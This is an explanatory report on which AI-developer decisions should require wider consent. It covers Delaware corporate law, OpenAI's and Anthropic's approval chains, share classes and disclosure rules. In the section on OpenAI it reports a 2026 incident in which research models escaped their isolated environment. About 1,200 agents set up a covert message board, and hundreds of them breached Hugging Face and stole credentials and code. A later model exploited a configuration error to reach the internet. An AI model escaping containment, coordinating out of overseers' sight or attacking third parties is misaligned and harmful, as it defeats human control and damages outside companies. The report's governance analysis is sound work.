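# Which decisions an AI developer should reserve for a supermajority or for stakeholder consent

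## What does it mean to reserve a decision for wider consent?

A reserved decision is one that a company's managers may not take without the agreement of a named wider body or a named majority. Most organisations have a few. The committee of a housing co-operative may repaint the stairwell without asking anyone, but it needs a vote of the members to sell the building. Company law similarly reserves decisions about the company's founding document, ownership and existence, while managers decide which products to make and when to sell them.

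That division is open to question at companies that develop advanced AI, because their products can harm people who neither own the company nor buy from it. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed and depends heavily on what developers choose to do and on how societies govern them. If he is right, it matters who makes those choices.

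### How a company decides by default

The usual reference point is Delaware law. About two thirds of publicly traded American companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to a somewhat dated count in Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*. Anthropic is also a Delaware company. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors, and the board appoints officers such as the chief executive, unless the bylaws (the company's internal rules) provide another method. In a large company, the directors leave most decisions to these executives and supervise them, which is called delegated management. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on information from officers and expert advisers, so a board may lawfully judge a model's safety from documents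 that its own executives prepared.

Shareholders choose who runs the business but do not run it themselves. They have the most influence at the yearly election of directors, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211*. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally also remove a director between elections without giving a reason. But if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders generally need a cause, and if one class of shares elects a director, that class decides on removal without cause.

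Besides voting in elections, shareholders vote on a short list of fundamental changes, including amendments to the charter, the founding document that fixes the company's purpose and the rights of its shares. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board must first propose the amendment, and holders of a majority of all outstanding voting shares must approve it unless the change is minor, such as a new company name. The Code requires the same majority for a merger agreement and, in *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, for dissolving the company or selling substantially everything it owns.

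A vote that requires a majority of all outstanding shares, such as a merger vote, is harder to win than an ordinary resolution. Under the default rule in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, an ordinary resolution needs only a majority of the shares present at a meeting where more than half of the shares are present, so holders of little more than a quarter of the company can carry it. In a merger vote, not voting has the same effect as voting no. The courts enforce the need for shareholder approval even in an emergency. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to let the board of an insolvent company sell all its assets without a shareholder vote, as the law firm Stradley explained in *Shareholder approval is required under Delaware law*.

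The power is a power to stop things, though. Shareholders cannot amend the charter against the board's will, a point that Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* stresses. The board's resolution can even keep open the option of dropping an amendment after shareholders have approved it. (Dissolution is an exception of sorts: shareholders can dissolve the company without the directors, but only if every one of them with a vote consents in writing.)

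Nothing on this list is a decision about a model. Training or releasing a model is a business decision, even if it is expensive or endangers people. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, explains that business decisions belong to the board and, through it, to the executives. This is only the default, and a company's charter may give some of the board's powers to other people, require more votes for certain actions, or create classes of shares with special rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of shares at Anthropic, only one of which the public can buy.

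### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of such companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, states that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Stakeholders are the people or groups a company's conduct affects, whether or not they own shares. Practical Law (2020) gives employees, creditors, customers and suppliers as examples, but an AI developer could plausibly affect many more.

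The public-benefit form gives these stakeholders no vote and almost no legal claim. Directors owe them no duty under the statute's public-benefit provisions. When a decision involves the three-way balance, directors meet their duties to the company and its shareholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company worth more than $100 million, shares worth at least $2 million. The company must report to its shareholders every two years on how it has served its purpose and the people affected, but it need not show the report to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

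So the directors of a public benefit corporation consider a wider range of interests, but the same people still make the decisions. A board could weigh every user's interests before a release, get the balance badly wrong, and still comply with the law. Giving stakeholders a part in the decision itself requires another mechanism.

### Consultation, approval rights, supermajorities and class votes

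Consultation is a duty to ask for views without a duty to follow them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, set up this kind of consultation. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Such a group can usefully raise objections with the people who decide, but it cannot stop them. A right only to advance notice is weaker still. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with the power to elect some of the company's directors, began in 2023 with a right to notice of certain key board actions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the trustees in turn had to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointing new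 trustees.

An approval right is the power of a person or body to prevent an action by withholding agreement. Shareholders have one when they vote on a merger. A company can also try to give one to a single person. One founder obtained a promise that the company would not commit to a range of significant transactions without the founder's prior approval, but the Delaware courts held that the promise, as part of a governance agreement, broke the rule that the board manages the company. The holder of an approval right does not have to persuade anybody, but can only block actions, not initiate them. For example, a body with an approval right over model releases could block a release but could not order a safer one.

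A supermajority is any required share of votes above one half, such as two thirds or 85%. It adds no new body to the decision. It raises the number of existing members who must agree, and so lowers the number who can block. On a board of seven, if the rule counts all seven seats, the figures are these:

| Rule | Votes needed to approve | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 | 4 |
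| Two thirds | 5 | 3 |
| Unanimity | 7 | 1 |

(Two thirds of seven is 4.67, which rounds up to five. In general, if a body of *n* members needs *k* votes, then *n* − *k* + 1 members can block.)

The words "all seven seats" matter because, by default, a Delaware board can act when a majority of its members attend, and a majority of those attending decides. Four directors out of seven can therefore hold a valid meeting, and three of them can bind the company. A two-thirds rule that counts only the directors present would still require just three votes at that meeting, since two thirds of four rounds up to three. A supermajority rule meant as a safeguard therefore has to specify the total to which the fraction applies.

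A voting rule's protection also depends on where it is written. When a charter requires a larger vote than the statute does, the Delaware Code allows the company to change or repeal that requirement only by the same larger vote. For example, if the charter requires five board votes for a decision, four directors cannot repeal that requirement and then make the decision themselves. A policy document on the company's website has no such protection.

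A class vote is a separate vote by the holders of one kind of share, whose agreement is needed whatever the other shareholders want. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery in *Salama v. Simon*, a company that wanted to authorise more shares of a class before 2023 needed a majority of all its outstanding shares and a majority of that class. Suppose a company has 900 ordinary shares and 100 special ones, each with one vote, and the board proposes to cut the rights of the special shares. The holders of all 900 ordinary shares and 40 of the special shares vote in favour. The amendment has 94% support, enough to pass under almost any supermajority rule, but it fails because it needed the votes of at least 51 special shares.

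The law gives a class of shareholders its own vote only for narrow reasons, chiefly when an amendment would harm the powers, preferences or special rights of that class. At Fox Corporation, holders of non-voting shares wanted a class vote on an amendment that shielded officers from paying damages for carelessness. The Delaware courts found that they had no right to one because the amendment took away no special right of their class. Shareholders who dislike a model release have an even weaker claim under the default rules, because a release doesn't amend the charter, so they would get a class vote only if the charter provided for it.

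A supermajority requirement helps most when the members of the body differ from one another. If one person picked all seven directors, five votes may be as easy to get as four. An approval right or a class vote is more likely to produce a refusal because it brings in people with a separate source of authority. Companies can also combine these devices so that one partly cancels the other. In the Anthropic arrangement that Morley and colleagues helped design, changing the Trust's powers ordinarily required the trustees' consent, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make the change without it.

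### The decisions in a model's life

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. For the purpose of deciding who must agree to what, a finer division is useful. In rough order, a developer has to decide on:

1. Starting a large training run. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In late 2026 Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks in order to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The decision can come up again partway through. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have structured safety documentation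 before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces what succeeds.
2. Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems before or without public release. Anthropic plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable.
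3. Limited release, to selected customers or outside testers.
4. General release, to anyone who signs up. The developer still runs the model on computers under its control, and can restrict it or switch it off.
5. Open-weight release, the publication of a model's parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. Nobody can call the copies back.
6. Withdrawal or halt: stopping a training run, ending internal use, or taking a released model out of service. OpenAI has a system that can stop the model output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order.
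7. Changing the rules that govern all of these. The rules mostly sit in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. The research organisation METR compared such policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include conditions for halting development and a procedure for updating the policy itself.

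Not every model goes through every step, since many never leave the company and most of those that do never become open-weight. A consent requirement also has different effects at different steps. If managers cannot get the agreement they need to start or release something, nothing happens, which is usually the cautious outcome, but if they cannot get the agreement they need to halt a run, it continues. No assembly can vote in 35 seconds, so a sensible rule might let one person stop a run but require wider consent to resume it. Changing the rules raises a separate problem, because managers who can rewrite a safety threshold on their own can get a model past it without breaking it.

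Which of these seven decisions, then, may managers take alone, which need something more, and whose agreement should count?

### Two reasons for asking more people

One reason to seek wider consent is to avoid mistakes. Executives work under commercial pressure. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported. People who have less to gain from speed, or who know different things, may notice a danger that the executives missed or explained away. On this view, wider consent is justified only if it improves decisions, and the people to ask are those with good judgment. A panel of independent evaluators might be ideal even if a bad release would harm none of them.

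The other reason is that some people may have a right to a say, whether or not their say improves the result. A patient's consent to an operation matters even when the surgeon is right about it. Likewise, people whom a release puts at risk might have a claim to take part in the decision even if they know nothing about machine learning. Including them means consulting a different and much larger group, and a procedure can satisfy one reason while failing the other. Five of seven well-informed directors might judge an open-weight release as accurately as any body could, without the people who bear the risk having any part in the decision. If all of those people took part in a public vote, the majority could still be wrong about the technical question.

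## Who decides today whether a model is trained, used internally and released?

At the leading developers, executives decide whether a model is trained, used internally and released. Specialists inside the company test the model and recommend safeguards, and the chief executive or a few senior colleagues accept or reject their advice. OpenAI is unusual because a committee of the nonprofit that controls it can stop a release that the executives want. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's power. It is also not publicly known whether the committee took any part in the decisions that led to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked another company.

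### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release, with advice from the company's Safety Advisory Group (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The group's members are leaders from different parts of the company. They judge which capability thresholds a model has crossed and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. The company may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards while it is still in development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

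The Safety and Security Committee is outside this chain but can interrupt it. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company. Its present powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed in return for 20 concessions, according to a critical review by the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). One concession lets the committee require changes to safety measures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Another requires the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. That is stricter than the three-way balance that Delaware law requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation.

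Whether this makes release a reserved decision depends on wording that OpenAI has not disclosed. The agreements with the states refer to a contractual approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that the committee must approve every release, or only that it can step in when it is worried, in which case a model is released unless the committee acts. It is also unclear whether the right covers starting a training run or using a model internally. The public terms mention halting releases and give the committee oversight of development, but oversight need not include a power to refuse.

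The committee is also less separate from the company than its place in the nonprofit suggests. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that every director of the Foundation except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the commercial company's board. The committee's other members were therefore reviewing the safety practices of a company they also helped to direct. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

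In November 2026 OpenAI said that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before they move from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet count on the model to behave well. Internal deployment removes much of that isolation by giving the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so staff first test whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors would detect it if it didn't. Before an external release they run further tests, and outsiders test the most capable models.

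OpenAI has been less specific about who must sign off. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions made at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them, according to a Japanese account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If these checks are optional, a model could apparently move from research into everyday use by staff without the group having reviewed it. Because the reviews come between stages, they don't cover the decision to start a training run.

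Stopping work takes fewer people than approving it. OpenAI's halt system, Control Room, acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of frontier research models stops. When monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system pauses the job automatically and alerts security staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes an alarm that needs human judgement, raised when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is less clear who may restart paused work.

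### How the committee has used its power

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. On many other occasions, Kolter said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter added that there had been no pushback. This suggests that the committee does look at models before release and that executives wait for it. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, or why. And since the executives agreed each time, the testimony cannot show what would happen if they refused.

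The July 2026 incident was a harder test, and it arose in research, where the committee's power is least clear. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing its models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. About 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code.

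OpenAI's staff had several opportunities to intervene, according to the chronology that Not For Private Gain assembled:

- In May, a team noticed that agents from separate environments were communicating on an improvised message board, but did not understand what it meant.
- On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity with the hacking test, and advised that stopping the test "was not required".
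- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- After the attack, a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly.

Employees made all of these decisions about testing. It is not publicly known whether anybody told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. A power to halt releases could hardly have prevented an attack by a model that nobody meant to release. To prevent it, the committee would have needed to hear about the warnings in June and to have the right to stop the test.

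OpenAI and its critics agree on much of what happened but disagree about how far the company was to blame. OpenAI says its monitors did not cover this test because it had concentrated them on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation.

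Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, partly because an OpenAI employee admitted that related incidents "have been happening for a while". California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own policies and tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The defendants include the nonprofit Foundation, whose committee California had relied on for oversight a year earlier. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

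OpenAI's own explanation supports the critics on the narrower question of consent, because a second opinion might catch a mistake like underestimating a model. But the committee might have underestimated the model too, especially if it heard only from the people who had already underestimated it.

### Who paused the training, and who restarted it?

After the incident, OpenAI immediately paused the research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided one by one which could resume. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

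OpenAI seems to have made these costly decisions without needing a vote. The August announcement doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the committee, so it gives neither a role in deciding when to resume. The largest run restarted at the end of August. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the forthcoming Astra model was the company's first to reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

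On September 20 another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alert was serious enough to fall under the 30-minute rule, the staff took far longer than the rule allows. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of protection against the same fault.

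The pauses are evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety without a committee forcing them to. The company has also held back finished models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. However, every pause in training came after something had gone wrong. Requiring outside consent might have made more difference before the July tests resumed, when the managers had a reason to continue and did not yet know how badly the tests could end.

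The committee needs good information to give a useful second opinion. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. This may accurately describe where the safety researchers work, but it is hard to reconcile with the committee's role under the 2025 agreements. The status of the staff on whom OpenAI's own reviewers rely is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

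Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 partly addressed the critics' complaints. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, became a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. This gave the Foundation a second director who is not also a director of the company, as the 2025 agreements had required within a year. He can also question the company's technical claims, though one more part-time director cannot do the work of a permanent staff.

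### Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The versions in force during 2025 gave the main decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff wrote one report on whether a model had reached a capability threshold and, if it had, another on whether the safeguards met the required standard. The two executives then decided whether to continue training or to deploy the model. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the reports with the board and with the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

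The trustees received notice, but neither they nor the board had to agree. The trustees had slightly more influence over the policy itself, because the board had to consult them before approving changes to it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the 2025 versions are better evidence of how the company arranged these decisions in the past than of who signs off now.

The trustees have strong indirect power because they can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and a board majority could order the chief executive to hold back a model. If the trustees learned of a release a few days ahead and thought it unsafe, they could try to persuade the board. If that failed, they would have to replace directors and hope that the new majority acted in time. This power is better suited to changing a company's direction over months than to stopping one release.

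Stokel-Walker found that it isn't immediately clear from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, had not seen "any explicit mandate" that such a decision go to the board. Anthropic's directors could legally take over the decision whenever they liked, because a release is a business decision. But outsiders cannot tell whether a dangerous release would go to the directors before it happened. An internal rule might require that, since a prospectus need not describe every procedure, but outsiders cannot count on a rule they have never seen.

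Frazier also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", partly because the founders helped to select the initial ones. Giving any body the power to block decisions involves the same gamble. OpenAI's committee has a clearer right to stop a release than Anthropic's trustees do, but the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and do not sit on its board. Neither company has given a clear right of refusal to a body whose members are all independent of the business.

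### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers have put less in writing about who decides. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reached an alert threshold, staff prepared a response plan, which internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved. The September 2025 version required an internal governance body to judge the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before general release. It extended this kind of review to large-scale internal deployment for models that could greatly speed up AI research. A council can bring in more points of view than a single executive, but these councils are part of the company whose models they review.

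Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, research and product teams assessed the remaining risk, with help from other reviewers where necessary. A leadership team could then approve the release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. At the time, Meta was publishing the parameters of its main models, so it could make an irreversible release with only this internal approval.

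xAI, now part of SpaceX, published its *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025. The framework described "risk owners", employees responsible for reducing particular dangers such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and provided for shutting a system down in an emergency. But it did not name anybody who had to approve a release.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else might block a release |
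|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, under its general powers; the trustees received notice |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Staff who prepare the safety case | Internal governance councils | No separate body named |
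| Meta (2025 framework) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | No separate body named |
| xAI (2025 framework) | Risk owners, for particular dangers | Not named | No separate body named |

The last column leaves out the ordinary powers of a parent company's board. Alphabet's directors could stop a Google DeepMind release, for example, just as they could stop any other Google product. These companies revise their frameworks often, so the entries dated 2025 may no longer match current practice.

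None of the five arrangements gives users, the public or employees as a group a vote on a release. OpenAI employees can propose disclosing a safety incident, but the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement about disclosure.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

Two sets of rules now require large developers to describe some of their internal decision-making. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure these processes are followed. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of their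 assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The statute does not prescribe how the decision is to be made, so developers have some choice over what to include in the published framework. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) for this purpose, alongside the older *Preparedness Framework*. According to Not For Private Gain, the new document is a weaker version of the old one that omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards and largely concerns models that OpenAI deploys externally. If that reading is right, an important part of the approval chain described above appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI did not write to satisfy SB 53. OpenAI responds that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes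 practices that go beyond what the law requires. This is a reasonable explanation for having two documents, but a company can more easily abandon practices that the law does not require.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more information about individual decisions. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assign responsibility for managing severe risks at different levels of the organisation, including oversight by the board or a similar body. For each model that the chapter covers, they must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to go ahead and describes how they made it, including whether anyone outside the company influenced it. Most of this information goes only to the regulator. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared in 2025,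 while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Signatories also promise to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves and judge whether a model meets them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can have a dangerous model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but developers do not need its permission before they train or release a model.

Neither SB 53 nor the code requires the consent of shareholders, employees, users or an independent committee. A developer could let its chief executive decide alone to release a model and still comply with both, as long as it followed its own framework and described the decision truthfully.

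## Which decisions do developers' charters already reserve?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added to the short list of decisions that Delaware law reserves for shareholders. The additions mostly govern who may change the company's purpose, sell the company, create new votes or replace its directors, and hardly any concern an AI model. OpenAI gave one shareholder, its nonprofit, a list of approval rights. Anthropic divided the votes among several classes of shares, so different groups decide different things.

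### OpenAI's six approvals

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities that hold assets in the state. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of the commercial company's shares called Class N. As long as it keeps them, it alone appoints the commercial company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company must also get the nonprofit's written approval before it does any of the following:

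1. Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines, a document in which a board typically sets out how it runs itself.
2. Amend the article of its charter that states its mission.
3. Agree to or complete a sale of material assets or a "deemed liquidation event", a term that usually covers mergers and sales that transfer control.
4. Issue more Class N shares.
5. Create or issue other shares that can vote in the election of directors, with an exception for certain uses of another class, Class B.
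6. Change its charter or bylaws in a way that would harm the nonprofit's rights as holder of Class N more than it harmed other shareholders.

Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the voting shares would decide on a new mission or a merger. Here the nonprofit can block either, however the other shareholders vote, as if it were the only voter in a class vote. Its approval right also seems to cover some sales too small to require a shareholder vote by statute.

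The rules on new shares and on changes to Class N protect the nonprofit's other rights. If the company could freely issue shares that elect directors, it could sell an investor the right to elect six of ten directors, and the nonprofit would lose control of the board while still holding all its Class N shares.

The memorandum also gives the nonprofit an approval right outside the list of six. The company must provide, free of charge, the services and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, models and employees. The nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable, and the company cannot end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent. The nonprofit could plausibly use this right to obtain the safety staff that its critics say it lacks.

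The protection these approvals give depends on who asks for them. An outside buyer for OpenAI would need approval from a nonprofit board with a legal duty to the mission and a clear right to refuse. But if OpenAI's management wanted a change, the company's board would be asking a nonprofit board made up largely of the same people. The memorandum addresses this conflict partly by requiring directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their duties to each, provided by the commercial company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. It does not require a supermajority of the nonprofit's board for any of the six approvals.

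### The Attorney General's 21 days

The nonprofit must notify the Attorney General at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights. It must give the same notice before it consents to moving either organisation's headquarters out of California.

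| Matter | Does the nonprofit have to approve? | Does the Attorney General get 21 days' notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Governance Guidelines | Yes | No |
| The company's mission | Yes | Yes |
| Merger or sale of control | Yes | Yes |
| Sale of material assets without a change of control | Yes | No |
| New Class N shares | Yes | No |
| Other new shares that elect directors | Yes, with an exception for Class B | Only if a charter amendment reduces Class N rights |
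| Charter changes that harm Class N | Yes | Yes, if the harm is material |
| Headquarters outside California | Not among the six approvals | Yes |

The notice requirement gives the Attorney General time to act, but no power to refuse. If the company's directors want to narrow its mission, for example, the nonprofit must send the Attorney General a notice with all the material facts at least 21 days before approving the new wording. The Attorney General can demand more information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. A notice that leaves out required information does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not start. After the 21 days, the nonprofit can approve the change even if the Attorney General objects. To prevent that, the Attorney General would have to change the directors' minds or go to court and rely on the state's powers over charities.

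OpenAI needs the state's consent only to end the memorandum, and both parties must put that agreement in writing. OpenAI therefore cannot free itself from the notice requirement just before making a change that the state would oppose.

The nonprofit must also tell the Attorney General in advance about material changes to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases. The memorandum doesn't specify how many days in advance, so the Attorney General might get less warning of a reduction in the committee's power than of a move to Nevada.

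### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's charter for its public offering in November 2026 divides the company's stock into five classes. Three of them carry votes but no claim on profits, which allows the company to separate control from ownership. The cover of Anthropic's October prospectus outlines the classes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
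| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most of the directors | No |

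OpenAI's Class N stock controls the board, while Anthropic's has no vote on general matters. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon held about 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google 13.4%. Two of the largest investors therefore have almost no part in shareholder decisions. Several holders of Class N also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts set conditions for financing and for what happens if Anthropic fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, although this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

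Anthropic's founders have a single Class F share, which keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares the company issues. If four of the seven founders agree, they can win a general vote even if every Class A shareholder opposes them. When a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg explained, so the Class A shareholders in effect decide.

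The share disappears once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. Before then, if only three founders were left and the same majority rule applied to them, two people would decide how to cast 50.1% of the votes.

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve founder control, according to *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report published by Business Standard. The main exception to the founders' control was the election of the board. The report compared the plan with the founders' arrangement at the software company Palantir.

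The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, so in practice the founders can choose them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through its single Class T share, which does not expire. The trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They choose their successors by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee.

The Trust's Class T shares carry no vote on the matters that go to Anthropic's shareholders generally. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, therefore overstates the Trust's direct power when it describes the Trust as able to stop the company's decisions.

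凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on a TechCrunch article, gives the most specific account of what employees might decide. One of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the Trust chooses someone for that seat, or removes the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote.

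This vote is probably a large part of why Class E exists, which fits Business Standard's earlier description of the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. But the prospectus's cover does not list the "limited matters", so Class E may also vote on matters other than the designated seat. Nothing in these accounts indicates that employees can vote on training or releasing a model.

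### Who would win a dispute at Anthropic?

The founders can fill three of the board's seven seats, and the Trust can fill another three without anyone else's approval. If the founders and trustees disagreed, the director in the designated seat could give either side a majority, and the employees might choose that director.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. The arithmetic makes this plausible, since three directors chosen by the founders and a sympathetic designated director would make four out of seven. The nominating committee is also not a neutral body. Its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

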